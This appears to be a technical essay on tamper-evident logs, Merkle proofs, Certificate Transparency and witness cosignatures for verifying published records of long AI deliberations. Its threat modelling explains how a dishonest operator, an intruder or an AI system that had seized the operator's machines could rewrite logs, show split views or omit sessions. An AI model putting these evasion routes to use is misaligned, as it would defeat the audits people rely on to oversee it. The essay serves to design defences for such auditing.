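# Tamper-evident logs and proofs of origin for records of AI deliberation

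## What a published AI deliberation record must be able to show

A tamper-evident log is a record built so that anyone who checks it can detect later changes. A proof of origin is evidence that a particular AI model produced a particular text. Both would matter a great deal if people came to rely on AI systems for reasoning too long for any person to follow. Suppose such systems reason for the equivalent of many years about a moral or constitutional question, and the public then has to decide whether to accept the conclusion. Having taken no part in the deliberation, the public would have only the record that somebody chose to publish and any evidence that came with it.

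The best-known proposal for very large-scale deliberation is the long reflection, which the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have promoted. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord described it as the second of three phases. Humanity first makes itself safe from existential catastrophe, then takes as long as it needs to work out what a good future would be, and only then builds it. In 2018 interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill imagined perhaps ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. He suggested that AI systems could do moral philosophy and supply arguments, while people would still judge what is right and wrong.

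*For A Deep Reflection* argues that AI-assisted reflection could at some point make more progress in a few years than humans would make in 1,000. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) proposes that AI systems make most high-stakes decisions, and notes that people might not believe AI answers that diverge from their own views. They may distrust the argument, or they may distrust the party that says an AI produced it. Technical evidence can help only with distrust of the party.

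Many of the tools already exist. *NovaFabric* (2026) seals whole sessions of AI agents with signatures, trusted timestamps and a log. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) describes a tamper-evident record of exchanges among several language models, and *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) proposes a log for deliberation between people and AI systems that links each clause of a final statement to the contributions behind it. Nobody has yet used such tools to justify a moral or constitutional conclusion to a whole public, so the main question is how well tools made for other purposes would work for this one.

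### A record of a million transcripts

One invented case serves as the example throughout. An organisation wants to know whether a new constitution should give legal rights to AI systems. It runs a language model on the question in many sessions, some to argue, some to criticise and some to summarise earlier sessions, and publishes 1,048,576 transcripts (2 to the power of 20, which keeps the arithmetic simple). The operator is the organisation that runs the AI systems and publishes the record. A verifier is anyone outside the operator who checks the record. An entry is one item in the record, such as a transcript with its inputs.

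Each transcript is about 10,000 tokens long. A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes, either a short word or a piece of a longer one. For example, a model might split "constitutional" into "constitution" and "al". In English a token averages roughly three quarters of a word, so a transcript has about 7,500 words and the record nearly 7.9 billion. The whole record takes up around 42 gigabytes as plain text, which fits on a phone, so the operator can easily publish everything. The difficulty is in reading it. At 250 words a minute, one transcript takes half an hour and the whole record takes 524,288 hours, or some 260 years for a person who reads 2,000 hours a year.

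The operator also publishes 20 reruns of the deliberation. It states that each started from the same inputs, that none received anything from the others, and that all 20 ended by recommending legal rights.

### Four claims about the record

A verifier may want to settle four different things here, and good evidence for one of them can be worthless for the rest.

A record has integrity if the operator has not changed, removed or reordered any entry after logging it. If transcript 40,000 contained a damaging objection to legal rights and the operator quietly softened the wording after a newspaper quoted it, an integrity check would expose the edit.

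Completeness means that the record contains everything the operator ran within a stated scope. According to *No Decision Without a Record* (2026), most work on records of AI agents examines whether somebody could alter or delete them unnoticed, which is a question of integrity. An operator could run three million sessions, log only the million that favor its preferred answer, and never alter an entry. That log would have perfect integrity but be incomplete. Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a smaller example in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, in which a firm's log of its AI agent's emails passes every signature check but lists three messages, while the mail gateway recorded four. They also argue that a claim about an AI agent can be checked only if someone has fixed in advance the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the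 rule for deciding. "We left nothing out" fails that test. "The record holds every session that we ran on this question, with any model, between 1 March and 30 April" comes much closer, although a verifier would still need to know which records could settle it.

The claim of origin is that the model the operator names produced each text from the inputs in the entry. Without evidence for this claim, readers can't rule out that staff wrote the transcripts by hand, or that the operator used a cheaper model or one trained further to favour the desired answer. *EigenAI* (2026), a paper from a vendor in this field, points out that today's cloud AI services give customers no cryptographic assurance that the claimed model ran on the claimed inputs. The inputs matter as much as the model, because an operator could rig the session by giving the named model a hidden instruction to favour legal rights.

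Separateness means that the operator computed each of the 20 reruns afresh, giving it the agreed starting inputs and nothing from the other runs. Suppose that the model would recommend legal rights in only half of its runs. Twenty separate runs would then all recommend them about once in a million attempts (one half to the power of 20). If the operator instead ran the deliberation once and fed the result to the other 19, all 20 would recommend legal rights half the time. The published texts could look much the same in both cases, but agreement among separate runs is much stronger evidence of what the model tends to conclude. An operator could also perform hundreds of separate reruns and publish only 20 that agree. This violates completeness rather than separateness, so a verifier who has checked only for copying will miss it.

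None of these four claims establishes that the reasoning is good. An operator could satisfy a verifier on all four with a million transcripts that repeat one bad argument. The operator also chose the question, the wording and the model, and 20 separate runs of one model share any biases from its training. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) proposes that the record of a decision state explicitly what it does not establish, and any deliberation record should state that it does not establish that its conclusion is right. The four claims are still worth proving because people need them to criticize the reasoning. Someone who finds a fallacy in transcript 40,000 has learned something about the model's reasoning only if the model wrote that transcript, and can show the fallacy to others only if the transcript stays unchanged. The same applies to any AI systems that people use to read the record for them.

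### The operator as the suspect

In security engineering, a threat model describes who might cheat and by what means. Here, the operator might cheat. It holds the data and the signing keys, so it can delete or rewrite any transcript before outsiders see it, and put a valid signature on the rewritten version. It also owns the machines, so it decides which model runs, on which inputs, and how many times. An intruder or disloyal employee with the same access could do the same, as could an AI system that had gained control of the operator's machines.

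Security measures often assume an opponent weaker than the party that owns the signing key. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), an auditor checks each signed record against the public key of the component that signed it. This catches tampering by anyone without the matching secret key, but not by the key's owner.

Zhao and colleagues' model is closer to the present case. The audited party writes and signs its own records and may omit actions it took, but it never records an action it did not take. The operator of an AI deliberation could both hide real sessions and invent ones that never ran. Zhao and colleagues also allow for an independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by other people, which an email must pass through on its way out. A session that the operator runs on its own machines and then discards may leave no trace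 anywhere else, which makes deliberation harder to audit than most of the cases that auditors of AI agents have studied.

The operator cannot forge another party's signature without that party's key, alter copies that other people have saved, or break sound cryptography. Evidence meant to convince someone who distrusts the operator has to rest on limits like these.

### Hashes, signatures, commitments and beacons

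Four basic tools recur in nearly every proposal.

A hash is a short fingerprint of data. The widely used function SHA-256 turns any input, whether one word or a whole transcript, into 256 bits, which software usually displays as 64 characters. For "hello" they begin 2cf24dba, and for "Hello" they begin 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same hash, and unless the function is broken, nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash. A verifier who saved the hash of transcript 40,000 last year can therefore quickly check whether today's version is identical. But if the saved hash exists only on the operator's server, the operator can replace it along with the transcript. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* similarly notes that a log in which each entry includes the hash of the previous one is tamper-evident only relative to a trusted copy of its latest hash.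 Hashes for all 1,048,576 transcripts take up about 34 megabytes, but a Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes, condenses them into a single value that anyone could print in a newspaper.

A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a private key, which the signer keeps secret. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Suppose the operator signs the sentence "Transcript 40,000 has the hash 2cf24dba…" and a journalist keeps a copy. If anyone changes a character of the sentence, the check fails. If the operator later signs a different hash for the same transcript, the journalist has two contradictory statements that only the operator's key could have signed. The main use of a signature against a dishonest signer is that the signer cannot easily disown what it signed. A valid signature is not evidence that the transcript is genuine, and by itself it does not establish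 when the operator signed the statement.

A commitment is a published value that fixes some data now and lets its author reveal the data later. The operator might use one to prove afterwards that it chose the rule for counting the reruns before they began, while keeping the rule from the people who write the starting inputs. Suppose the rule is either "majority" or "unanimous". The operator joins the chosen word to a long random string, hashes the two together and publishes the hash. When the reruns are over, it releases the word and the string, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare. Without the random string, an outsider could hash both words and see which one matched. A dishonest operator could still publish one commitment to "majority" and another to "unanimous" in different places, then open whichever suits it, so verifiers have to know beforehand which commitment counts.

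A public randomness beacon publishes random values at set times, and nobody can predict or choose them beforehand. The University of Colorado Boulder and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed one such beacon, CURBy. NIST says its numbers come from a Bell test, a quantum experiment with inherently random results. Each successful run produces a pulse of 512 bits, according to *Traceable random numbers from a non-local quantum advantage* (2025). Palfree's *A Yarn of Randomness* (2024) lists jury selection and ballot audits among the uses of such beacons.

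An audit of transcripts works much like an audit of ballots. Suppose a verifier can closely examine only 25 transcripts. If the operator chooses them, it will choose clean ones, and if the verifier chooses, the public may suspect a deal with the operator. So the two agree in advance to use the beacon's first pulse after noon on a set day. Numbering 1,048,576 transcripts takes exactly 20 bits each, so the first 500 bits of the pulse select 25. The operator must commit to every transcript before the pulse appears, or it could wait to see which ones the beacon selects and clean up only those.

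### Four answers and three disputes

Researchers and engineers have combined these tools, along with some special hardware, into four main approaches. In the first, the operator keeps a public log, and outside witnesses check that entries are only added, never changed or removed. The second uses attesting hardware, chips that sign a statement about which software they are running. In the third, verifiers re-run the model on the recorded inputs and compare the results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes something similar for treaties, with a verifier repeating randomly chosen parts of the work. The fourth uses cryptographic proofs that a given model produced a given text. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes proofs that need less computation and aims to detect whether a server used a model that behaves very differently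 from the one its operator promised.

Three points remain in dispute even when each answer is put in its strongest form: whether anyone can show that a record is complete, whether anyone can show that reruns were separate, and who will be able to check the evidence and for how long. That time could be long. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that a long reflection should aim for conclusions that people in a thousand years would still agree with.

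## Append-only logs: showing that no entry was changed

Inventors used to keep laboratory notebooks to prove when they had an idea. They wrote in them every day, left no blank pages, and had a notary or manager sign them occasionally. The pages were numbered and sewn in, so removing or adding one left marks. But someone can change a digital file without leaving marks. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) set out to replace the notebook with cryptography, and the logs that an AI operator might use today build on their idea.

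### Linked timestamps

Haber and Stornetta described a service that dates documents for its clients. A client sends the hash of a document, and the service adds the date, signs the result and returns it as a certificate. The signature does not stop the service from signing a false date as a favour, so they made each certificate depend on the ones before it. Certificate 500 contains its client's hash and the time, the hash and time from certificate 499, and a further hash that fixes the earlier links. After handling the next request, the service tells client 500 who made it. Anyone who doubts certificate 500 can ask client 501 for their certificate, which should contain client 500's hash, and can then go on to client 502 and beyond.

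To back-date a document to last March, a service would have to insert the document's hash into certificates that other clients have held since then. To date a document to next March, it would need hashes that clients have not submitted yet. According to Haber and Stornetta, the only remaining way to cheat is to invent a whole chain of certificates long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. The scheme depends on clients keeping their certificates. In a variant, each certificate links to several earlier ones, so a challenger can check it with any of the next several clients.

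They also described a scheme with no central service. The document's hash determines which *k* people from a public directory must each sign the hash and the time. A forger then needs a document whose hash selects only accomplices. If half the people in the directory would cooperate with the forger and *k* is 20, finding one takes about a million attempts on average (2 to the power of 20), which a computer can make in seconds by varying the spaces in the text. If *k* is 100, it takes about 10 to the power of 30 attempts, which is too many to be practical.

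According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), the company Surety has maintained a chain of linked hashes since 1995, the longest-running chain of its kind. Photographs from 2018 show Haber with the chain's then-current hash printed in the New York Times. To alter an older entry unnoticed, Surety would have to replace the newspapers in homes and libraries.

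The operator of an AI deliberation could hash each day's transcripts into a log and timestamp only the log, as Haber and Stornetta suggest a company do with its documents. They expect this to work best when nobody knows, on the day, which documents will later turn out to be incriminating. If a newspaper later quotes an objection from transcript 40,000, it is too late for the operator to soften it. However, an AI operator, unlike a company in 1991, could have another model read every transcript for embarrassing passages before the evening timestamp. The timestamp shows that a transcript existed by a certain time, but the operator could have redrafted it many times before then. Logging each transcript sooner after its session ends gives the operator less time to change it.

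### A chain of three entries

A hash chain applies the same linking to a single log. Take three transcripts. T1 argues that legal rights should follow from a capacity to suffer. T2 objects that an owner could copy one AI system a million times and so multiply its votes. T3 summarises the two. Write H(a, b) for the hash of a joined to b. The operator computes:

- C1 = H(0, T1)
- C2 = H(C1, T2)
- C3 = H(C2, T3)

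The newest value, here C3, is the head of the chain. It depends on all three transcripts and their order.

If the operator deletes the words about votes from T2 and changes nothing else, a verifier who recomputes the chain gets a different value for C2 and detects the change. If the operator replaces C2 as well, the published C3 no longer matches. If it also replaces C3, every equation holds again, and a verifier who has only the operator's current files will find nothing wrong. Rewriting the chain takes little computing time. A computer that hashes 500 megabytes a second can rebuild it for all 42 gigabytes of the million-transcript record in under a minute and a half.

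An outsider who saved the original C3 would detect the change, because the rewritten chain ends in a different value. Saving C2 would also be enough, but saving C1 would not, since C1 depends only on T1. A saved head protects only the entries up to that head, so outsiders have to collect heads regularly for as long as the log grows.

The same limit applies to logs for AI agents. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) presents a gateway that permits or refuses AI agents' actions and records each decision in a hash chain. The gateway can check the chain by recomputing it from the start and reporting the first break. Because this check would miss a rewrite of the entire log, the gateway also makes the chain's current head available for storage elsewhere.

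### Erasing keys so that an intruder cannot rewrite the past

An honest operator might later lose control of its machines. Schneier and Kelsey's 1998 paper *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* describes a log that limits what an intruder can do to older entries. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee called this property forward integrity.

The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere start with a shared secret key, A1. After writing the first entry, the logging machine uses A1 to compute a tag over the chain so far, which nobody without the key could produce. It then hashes A1 to get the next key, A2, and erases A1. It repeats these steps for each entry, using A2 for the second, A3 for the third, and so on. An intruder who breaks in after entry 100 finds only A101 and can't feasibly work backwards to the earlier keys. The intruder can therefore delete old entries but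 can't write replacements with valid tags. The trusted machine kept A1, so it can recompute every key and detect the gap.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that after a break-in, the intruder controls what the machine logs. They also assume that the machine erases its old keys. An operator who is dishonest from the start can keep a copy of A1, regenerate every later key, and put a valid tag on any altered transcript. Outsiders can't verify that a key was erased, and they can't check the tags either, because anyone who can check a tag also holds the key needed to forge it. Later designs use public-key signatures that anyone can check, but an operator could keep copies of the signing keys too.

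Forward integrity is useful against an intruder who breaks in later, or an AI system that gains control of an honest operator's machines, but it gives the public almost no reason to trust the operator. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) drops the assumption that the operator starts out honest. In its model, one untrusted party writes and signs the whole log, and auditors repeatedly demand proof that the latest version agrees with earlier ones.

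Schneier and Kelsey proposed a technique that helps against a dishonest operator, in which two logging machines exchange their current heads and each writes the other's head into its own log. They had electronic wallets in mind, but two rival organisations running AI deliberations could exchange heads every hour. If one of them later changed its earlier entries, its log would contradict the head recorded in its rival's log.

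### A tree of eight entries

Checking one entry in a hash chain takes a lot of data. Suppose the operator has chained the hashes of the transcripts rather than their full text. To confirm that transcript 40,000 is in a chain with a known head, a verifier needs the hash of each of the 1,008,576 transcripts after it, or about 32 megabytes. A laptop can handle that easily, but it is a lot for someone checking a single quotation on a phone, and the amount grows with the log. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach give an average of 40 million hashes, or 800 megabytes.

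They used a Merkle tree instead. With eight transcripts, the operator hashes each one to get H1 to H8. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one hash is left. The labels below show which transcripts each hash covers.

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Root | H1–8 |
| Two halves | H1–4, H5–8 |
| Four pairs | H1–2, H3–4, H5–6, H7–8 |
| Eight transcripts | H1, H2, H3, H4, H5, H6, H7, H8 |

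Changing a comma in transcript 3 changes H3, H3–4, H1–4 and the root. The other hashes stay the same, which is why the proofs can be short.

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard for public logs of website certificates, uses nearly the same tree. As an added precaution, the log's keeper puts a 0 byte in front of each entry and a 1 byte in front of each pair of hashes before hashing them. Without these bytes, a dishonest keeper could pass off a pair of hashes from inside the tree as an entry.

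### Proving that an entry is in the log

An inclusion proof shows that a given entry lies beneath a given root. Suppose that a reader has transcript 3 and a copy of the root from a source she trusts. The operator sends her three hashes, H4, H1–2 and H5–8, and she does the following:

1. She hashes transcript 3 to get H3.
2. She hashes H3 with H4 to get H3–4.
3. She hashes H1–2 with H3–4 to get H1–4.
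4. She hashes H1–4 with H5–8 and compares the result with the root.

If the two match, transcript 3 is in the log at position 3, word for word. She can check this without seeing the other seven transcripts or trusting the hashes the operator sent. To make an altered transcript produce the same root, the operator would have to find two different inputs with the same hash somewhere along the path, which is infeasible while the hash function is unbroken.

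Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A proof for a log of eight entries contains three hashes, and one for the record's 1,048,576 entries contains 20. At 32 bytes per hash, the 20 hashes take up 640 bytes, compared with about 40,000 bytes for the transcript. A log of a billion entries would need 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. An outlet that quotes transcript 40,000 could easily attach the proof.

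Someone who downloads the whole record doesn't need inclusion proofs, because they can rebuild the tree and compare roots. The proofs help the much larger number of people who will look at only a few transcripts.

### Proving that the log only grew

An inclusion proof covers only one root, but the operator signs a new root whenever it adds transcripts and could change an old transcript at the same time. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (Cox, 2019) describes clients who suspect a log's operator of adding an entry one day and removing it the next. A consistency proof shows that the newer tree contains everything in the older one, unchanged and in the same order.

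Suppose that a journalist saved the root when the log had six transcripts. In that smaller tree, the root was the hash of H1–4 with H5–6. The log now has eight transcripts and a new root. The operator sends the journalist H1–4, H5–6 and H7–8, and the check has three steps:

1. The journalist hashes H1–4 with H5–6 and compares the result with the saved root. A match means that these two hashes really do fix the six original transcripts.
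2. The journalist hashes H5–6 with H7–8 to get H5–8.
3. The journalist hashes H1–4 with H5–8 and compares the result with the new root.

Both calculations use the same H1–4 and H5–6. If the operator had softened the wording of transcript 3 in the meantime, the saved root would require the old value of H1–4 and the new root would require a different one, so no single set of hashes would pass both comparisons.

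According to the IETF, a proof for a log of *n* entries needs at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 1 hashes. For the million-transcript record, that is 21 hashes, or 672 bytes. Someone who saved the log's 32-byte hash last year can use the proof to check that the operator has not changed or removed any transcript logged by then, without downloading the transcripts. A transparency log is a public log whose operator must supply such proofs.

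The proofs work only if people ask for them. Crosby and Wallach insist that each root needs some chance of being audited, because a keeper who knows that nobody will check a root can tamper with the entries that root commits to. They suggest checking a random sample. If auditors check 1 percent of roots, a keeper who tampers 500 separate times has less than a 1 percent chance of escaping detection. But a keeper who tampers once has a 99 percent chance, and softening one decisive objection might be all that an operator needs. Sampling is therefore a poor choice here. It is also unnecessary, because if the operator published a root every hour for a year, the proofs linking them all would take up about 6 megabytes.

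Even constant checking leaves two gaps. An operator could show different histories to different people, each with valid proofs, unless outside witnesses make sure that everyone sees the same roots. The operator could also leave a session out of the log, leaving no entry to check.

### Speed, and searches that leave nothing out

Crosby and Wallach tested their design on system messages from 13 servers in their department. They collected four million messages over 106 hours and replayed them 20 times to make a log of 80 million. The prototype, running on one core of a desktop processor of the time, added 1,750 events a second and signed a new root after each one. At that rate, the operator could log all 1,048,576 transcripts in ten minutes. Signing took 83 percent of the processing time, and the rate rose to 10,500 events a second when the signing was done elsewhere.

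In the prototype, an inclusion proof for a random event averaged 3,100 bytes, more than the hashes alone would take up, partly because the prototype stored searchable labels next to each hash. It produced 8,600 proofs a second for recent events still in memory, but only 32 a second when it had to fetch old events from disk. Operators today would have faster machines, but would also need a newer hash function, since researchers have broken SHA-1, which the prototype used. The computation required is clearly not a good reason for an operator to decline to keep such a log.

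The labels let a reader check that a search has returned every labelled transcript, even in a record that nobody can read in full. Suppose that each transcript ends with a recommendation for or against legal rights, and that the operator labels every "against" transcript. The operator also labels each hash higher in the tree that has a labelled transcript beneath it, and includes the labels in the hashing. A reader can then ask for every "against" transcript. If there are only two, transcripts 3 and 6, the operator sends them along with unlabelled hashes for the rest of the tree: H1–2, H4, H5 and H7–8. The reader recomputes the root and confirms that none of those hashes has a label, so the operator can't leave out a labelled transcript without being detected.

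The operator could still fail to label a transcript. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that an event's labels carry no guarantee if nobody audits the event. With a simple published rule, such as "label the transcript if its last line recommends against", anyone with the full 42 gigabytes could check every label automatically. A vaguer label, such as "contains a strong objection", would leave the operator a good deal of discretion over which transcripts to label.

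### Removing private passages

Some passages will have to be removed from a public record. A session might draw on a person's medical history, or the operator might notice only after logging a transcript that it includes dangerous technical details. With a plain hash chain, deleting such a passage looks exactly like tampering.

Kodathala's gateway avoids the problem by storing a digest (hash) of the sensitive content in each row of the log, alongside the content itself in encrypted form. The chain covers the digests and the gateway's decisions but not the encrypted content. When the retention period ends, the gateway erases the encrypted content, marks the row as redacted and adds a new entry recording the redaction. The chain still verifies because the row and its digest stay in place. Kodathala calls this crypto-erasure. In a common variant, the operator encrypts each passage under its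 own key and later erases only the key, which also makes any backup copies of the encrypted passage unreadable.

The same approach would work for transcripts in a Merkle tree. The operator would split transcript 40,000 into passages and build the transcript's entry from the passages' digests. The operator should compute each digest from the passage joined to a long random string, as in a commitment, so that nobody can recover a short passage such as a phone number by guessing. When the operator erases a passage, it should erase the string too.

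A dishonest operator could also misuse redaction by removing a damaging objection and claiming that the passage named a private person. Verifiers would see where a passage was missing, but could not tell from the digest whether the claim was true. Anyone who had saved both the passage and its random string could prove what the passage contained. If nobody had, the public would be relying on the operator's word, so an outside reviewer should read each passage before the operator erases it.

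Crosby and Wallach offer a partial safeguard called safe deletion. The keeper and the auditors agree on a rule for which entries the keeper must retain, and the tree's labels then let the keeper prove that everything it deleted fell outside the rule. In a test on the original four million events, Crosby and Wallach simulated deleting 98 percent of the log, keeping only one server's messages and enough of the tree to prove that none of those messages had been deleted. An operator could adopt a rule against deleting a transcript's final recommendation. It is harder to determine whether a passage is really private, and the tree's labels cannot prove it.

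## Outside witnesses: stopping a log keeper from showing two histories

A consistency proof shows a journalist that today's log extends the one she saved last week, but not that other people see the same log. An operator who shows them a different log is committing a fraud that security engineers call a split view, or equivocation.

### Two logs that pass every check

Suppose that transcript 3 in the earlier log of eight transcripts contains a damaging objection to legal rights, and that a respected auditor will report on whether the deliberation took objections seriously. The operator writes a second version of transcript 3 with a weaker objection, builds a tree with each version, and signs both roots.

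| | Auditor's log | Public's log |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript 3 | Original objection | Weakened objection |
| The other seven transcripts | Identical | Identical |
| Signed root | R | R* |
| Inclusion proofs | Pass against R | Pass against R* |
| Later consistency proofs | Pass from R | Pass from R* |

When the operator adds eight more transcripts, it adds them to both trees, and everyone's checks still pass. The auditor truthfully reports that the log verifies and that the deliberation faced a strong objection. Readers find that their log verifies too, and assume that her report is about the record they were shown. The fraud also takes little extra computation, since the operator needs only 21 more hashes to compute the second root for the full record of 1,048,576 transcripts.

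However, the operator has to keep the two audiences apart permanently, because the trees differ at transcript 3 and no later root can extend both. If the auditor and even one reader ever compare their roots for the eight-transcript log, they will find two different roots for the same log size, both signed by the operator. Anyone can check that evidence, and the operator's only defense would be to claim that somebody stole its key. The remedies for split views all work by making sure this comparison happens.

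### Certificate Transparency

The largest working example of public logging protects websites. When a browser connects to a bank, it must verify that the public key it receives is the bank's. Companies called certificate authorities vouch for this by signing certificates, and any authority that a browser trusts can issue a certificate for any site. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates. Somebody used one to intercept the Google traffic of people in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in weeks before the public learned of it.

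Engineers at Google responded by designing Certificate Transparency (CT). An authority sends each new certificate to several public logs, and each log returns a signed promise to include it. Browsers reject certificates without enough promises. Monitors download the logs and look for certificates that nobody should have issued, so a bank can learn that a stranger has obtained one in its name. *CTng* (Kong, James and colleagues, 2026) counts six log keepers and 13 organisations that run monitors.

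In 2015 Chrome began to require CT logging for one class of certificates, and that September Google found a certificate for google.com in the logs that it had never requested. Symantec, a large certificate authority, had issued it and said it was a test. Symantec first counted 23 such test certificates, but outsiders quickly found more in the logs, and the final count was over 2,600. After further failures, browsers stopped trusting Symantec's certificates in 2018. The logs supplied the evidence, but Symantec had to take it seriously because browsers could refuse its certificates. An AI operator would face similar pressure only if newspapers, courts and the software used to read the record refused transcripts without proof of logging.

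In 2020 DigiCert found that attackers had probably gained access to the signing key of one of its logs. In 2021 a single flipped bit, probably from a hardware fault, corrupted a hash in another DigiCert log. By then the log had signed a root that did not match its real entries. The log could be repaired only by finding a certificate that matched the corrupted hash, which is infeasible. An honest AI operator could have the same accident and appear to have cheated, so operators would be wise to enter their transcripts in more than one log.

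### How well CT guards against split views

Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires promises from two logs for a certificate valid for up to 180 days, and from three for a longer-lived one. At least two of the logs must belong to different organisations, so one dishonest keeper isn't enough to hide a certificate. But Kong and colleagues point out that the certificate authority chooses the logs, so a corrupt authority could choose corrupt ones. Chrome used to require that one of the logs be Google's. According to Hardenize's *Chrome removes one Google log requirement from CT policy*, it dropped that rule in April 2022, after it began auditing the promises. In these audits, Chrome checks whether some of the certificates its users have encountered are in the logs.

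Kong and colleagues write that CT has no mechanism to verify that a log keeper shows everyone the same history, but Google does test for this. The compliance tests in its *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* include confirming that logs are "append-only and consistent from every point of view", and Acer's *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (2025) describes near-real-time checks that the logs' trees are consistent. Such tests make a split view riskier, but a log keeper who recognised Google's machines could show them a clean history and show victims another. Users also have to rely on Google to run the tests. An AI deliberation with a single official auditor would have the same weakness.

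### Logs made of plain files

Logs built to the original 2013 CT standard answer each request from a database. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, reports that such logs were costing Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, close to a million dollars a year. One of its test logs failed when the database reached a size limit. Readers who tried to download everything overloaded the servers, and the limits that keepers imposed in response slowed the monitors down. The standard also let keepers promise to add a certificate later, usually within 24 hours, and the keepers of several important logs broke that promise.

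In 2023 Filippo Valsorda proposed a type of log that publishes its tree as plain files called tiles. Each full tile holds 256 hashes or certificates and never changes, so any web host can serve it. Readers compute the proofs themselves. These logs assign a certificate its position before returning the promise to include it, which largely prevents missed deadlines. The hashes for the million-transcript record would fill 4,113 tiles, and a reader could check transcript 40,000 against a trusted root with three of them.

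Chrome began accepting tile-based logs in March 2025, but at first each certificate also needed a promise from an older log (DeBlasio 2025, *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*). That November, DeBlasio proposed dropping this condition (*Discussion*, 2025), and Google's current policy no longer contains it. Let's Encrypt set 28 February 2026 as the shutdown date for its older logs, and its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* page now describes them as logs it "formerly ran". Several other large authorities still relied on the older type, according to a spring 2026 post, *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*.

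*Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format that builds public logging into certificates, partly because signatures that resist quantum computers are large. An AI operator could similarly put each transcript's inclusion proof in the published file.

### Gossip between readers

The simplest remedy for a split view is for readers to exchange the signed roots they have received, a practice engineers call gossip. Suppose the operator shows an altered log to one reader in 1,000. If two readers picked at random compare roots, they will find a difference only about once in 500 tries. But if a deceived reader compares roots with another reader picked at random, the chance of finding a difference is 99.9 percent. Even a little gossip can therefore expose an operator that tries to deceive a few readers, provided those readers take part.

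Gossip works only if readers can reach one another by a route the operator doesn't control. A page for comparing roots on the operator's website would be useless, because the operator could show each visitor a version that matches their root. If the operator showed the same false log to everyone in a country whose government filtered the internet, readers there might compare roots for years and find nothing wrong. Gossip also detects the fraud only after some readers have relied on the false log.

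Researchers proposed gossip protocols for CT, but according to Kong and colleagues nobody has standardised or deployed them. One difficulty is that a browser that passes on the promises it has seen may reveal which sites its user visits. That risk would matter less for an AI deliberation, where everyone reads the same log. Newspapers in several countries could print the current root every week, as Surety prints its hash in the New York Times.

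Kong and colleagues propose that monitors do the comparing instead. In their design, monitors exchange what each log has shown them and jointly sign the version they agree on, so a browser needs an update from only one monitor. The joint signature requires more monitors than the number that may be corrupt. Their prototype supports 32 monitors and tolerates up to eight corrupt ones. The design assumes that honest monitors' clocks roughly agree and that these monitors can reach one another within a known time, so an opponent who could cut the links between them would undermine it.

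### Witnesses who sign the root

Readers don't have to compare roots themselves if outside parties, called witnesses, check each root before the operator publishes it. A witness remembers the last root it signed for a log. When the operator produces a new one, the witness asks for a consistency proof from the old root to the new, and signs only if the proof passes. The specification *tlog cosignature* defines the format of these signatures, called cosignatures. Readers' software accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

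Suppose the AI operator's log has eight witnesses: three universities, two newspapers, a court, a national library and a rival AI company. Readers' software requires signatures from any five. To maintain the split view, the operator needs five signatures on R and five on R*. With only eight witnesses, at least two must sign both. An honest witness would refuse because no consistency proof can connect the two histories, so the operator needs at least two accomplices.

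Two accomplices are also enough. The operator shows R to three of the six honest witnesses and R* to the other three. Each group signs in good faith, the accomplices sign both, and each root ends up with five signatures. With only one accomplice, the operator would need four honest witnesses for each root, or eight in all, but there are only seven.

In general, if readers require *k* signatures from *n* witnesses, at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses have to sign both histories. A higher threshold makes fraud harder but also makes it easier for absent witnesses to halt the log:

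| Signatures required from 8 witnesses | Accomplices needed for a split view | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 |

A threshold of four would give no protection, since the operator could send each history to half of the witnesses. For a record meant to settle a constitutional question, six or seven would be better than five. The higher threshold might sometimes delay new roots, but a deliberation log can wait a day for a witness to come back online, whereas a website often can't wait that long for its certificate.

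The operator's trick with two accomplices works only if the honest witnesses never compare the roots they signed. If every witness publishes each root it signs, anyone can see that three have signed R and three have signed R*. To avoid leaving that evidence, the operator would have to show all the honest witnesses the same history and get all five signatures needed for the other root from accomplices. Requiring witnesses to publish what they sign would strengthen the scheme with little extra work.

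The calculation also assumes that everyone uses the same eight witnesses. In a 2022 discussion on the mailing list of Sigsum, a transparency log for signatures, Niels pointed out that if a reader and a monitor trust entirely separate sets of witnesses, a log operator can show each set a different tree and nobody will notice. If the auditor relied on eight European witnesses and the public on eight Asian ones, the operator could deceive both without any witness colluding. Niels also suggested that the operator should have to commit to a root before learning which witness is requesting it, which would make it harder to choose which history to show.

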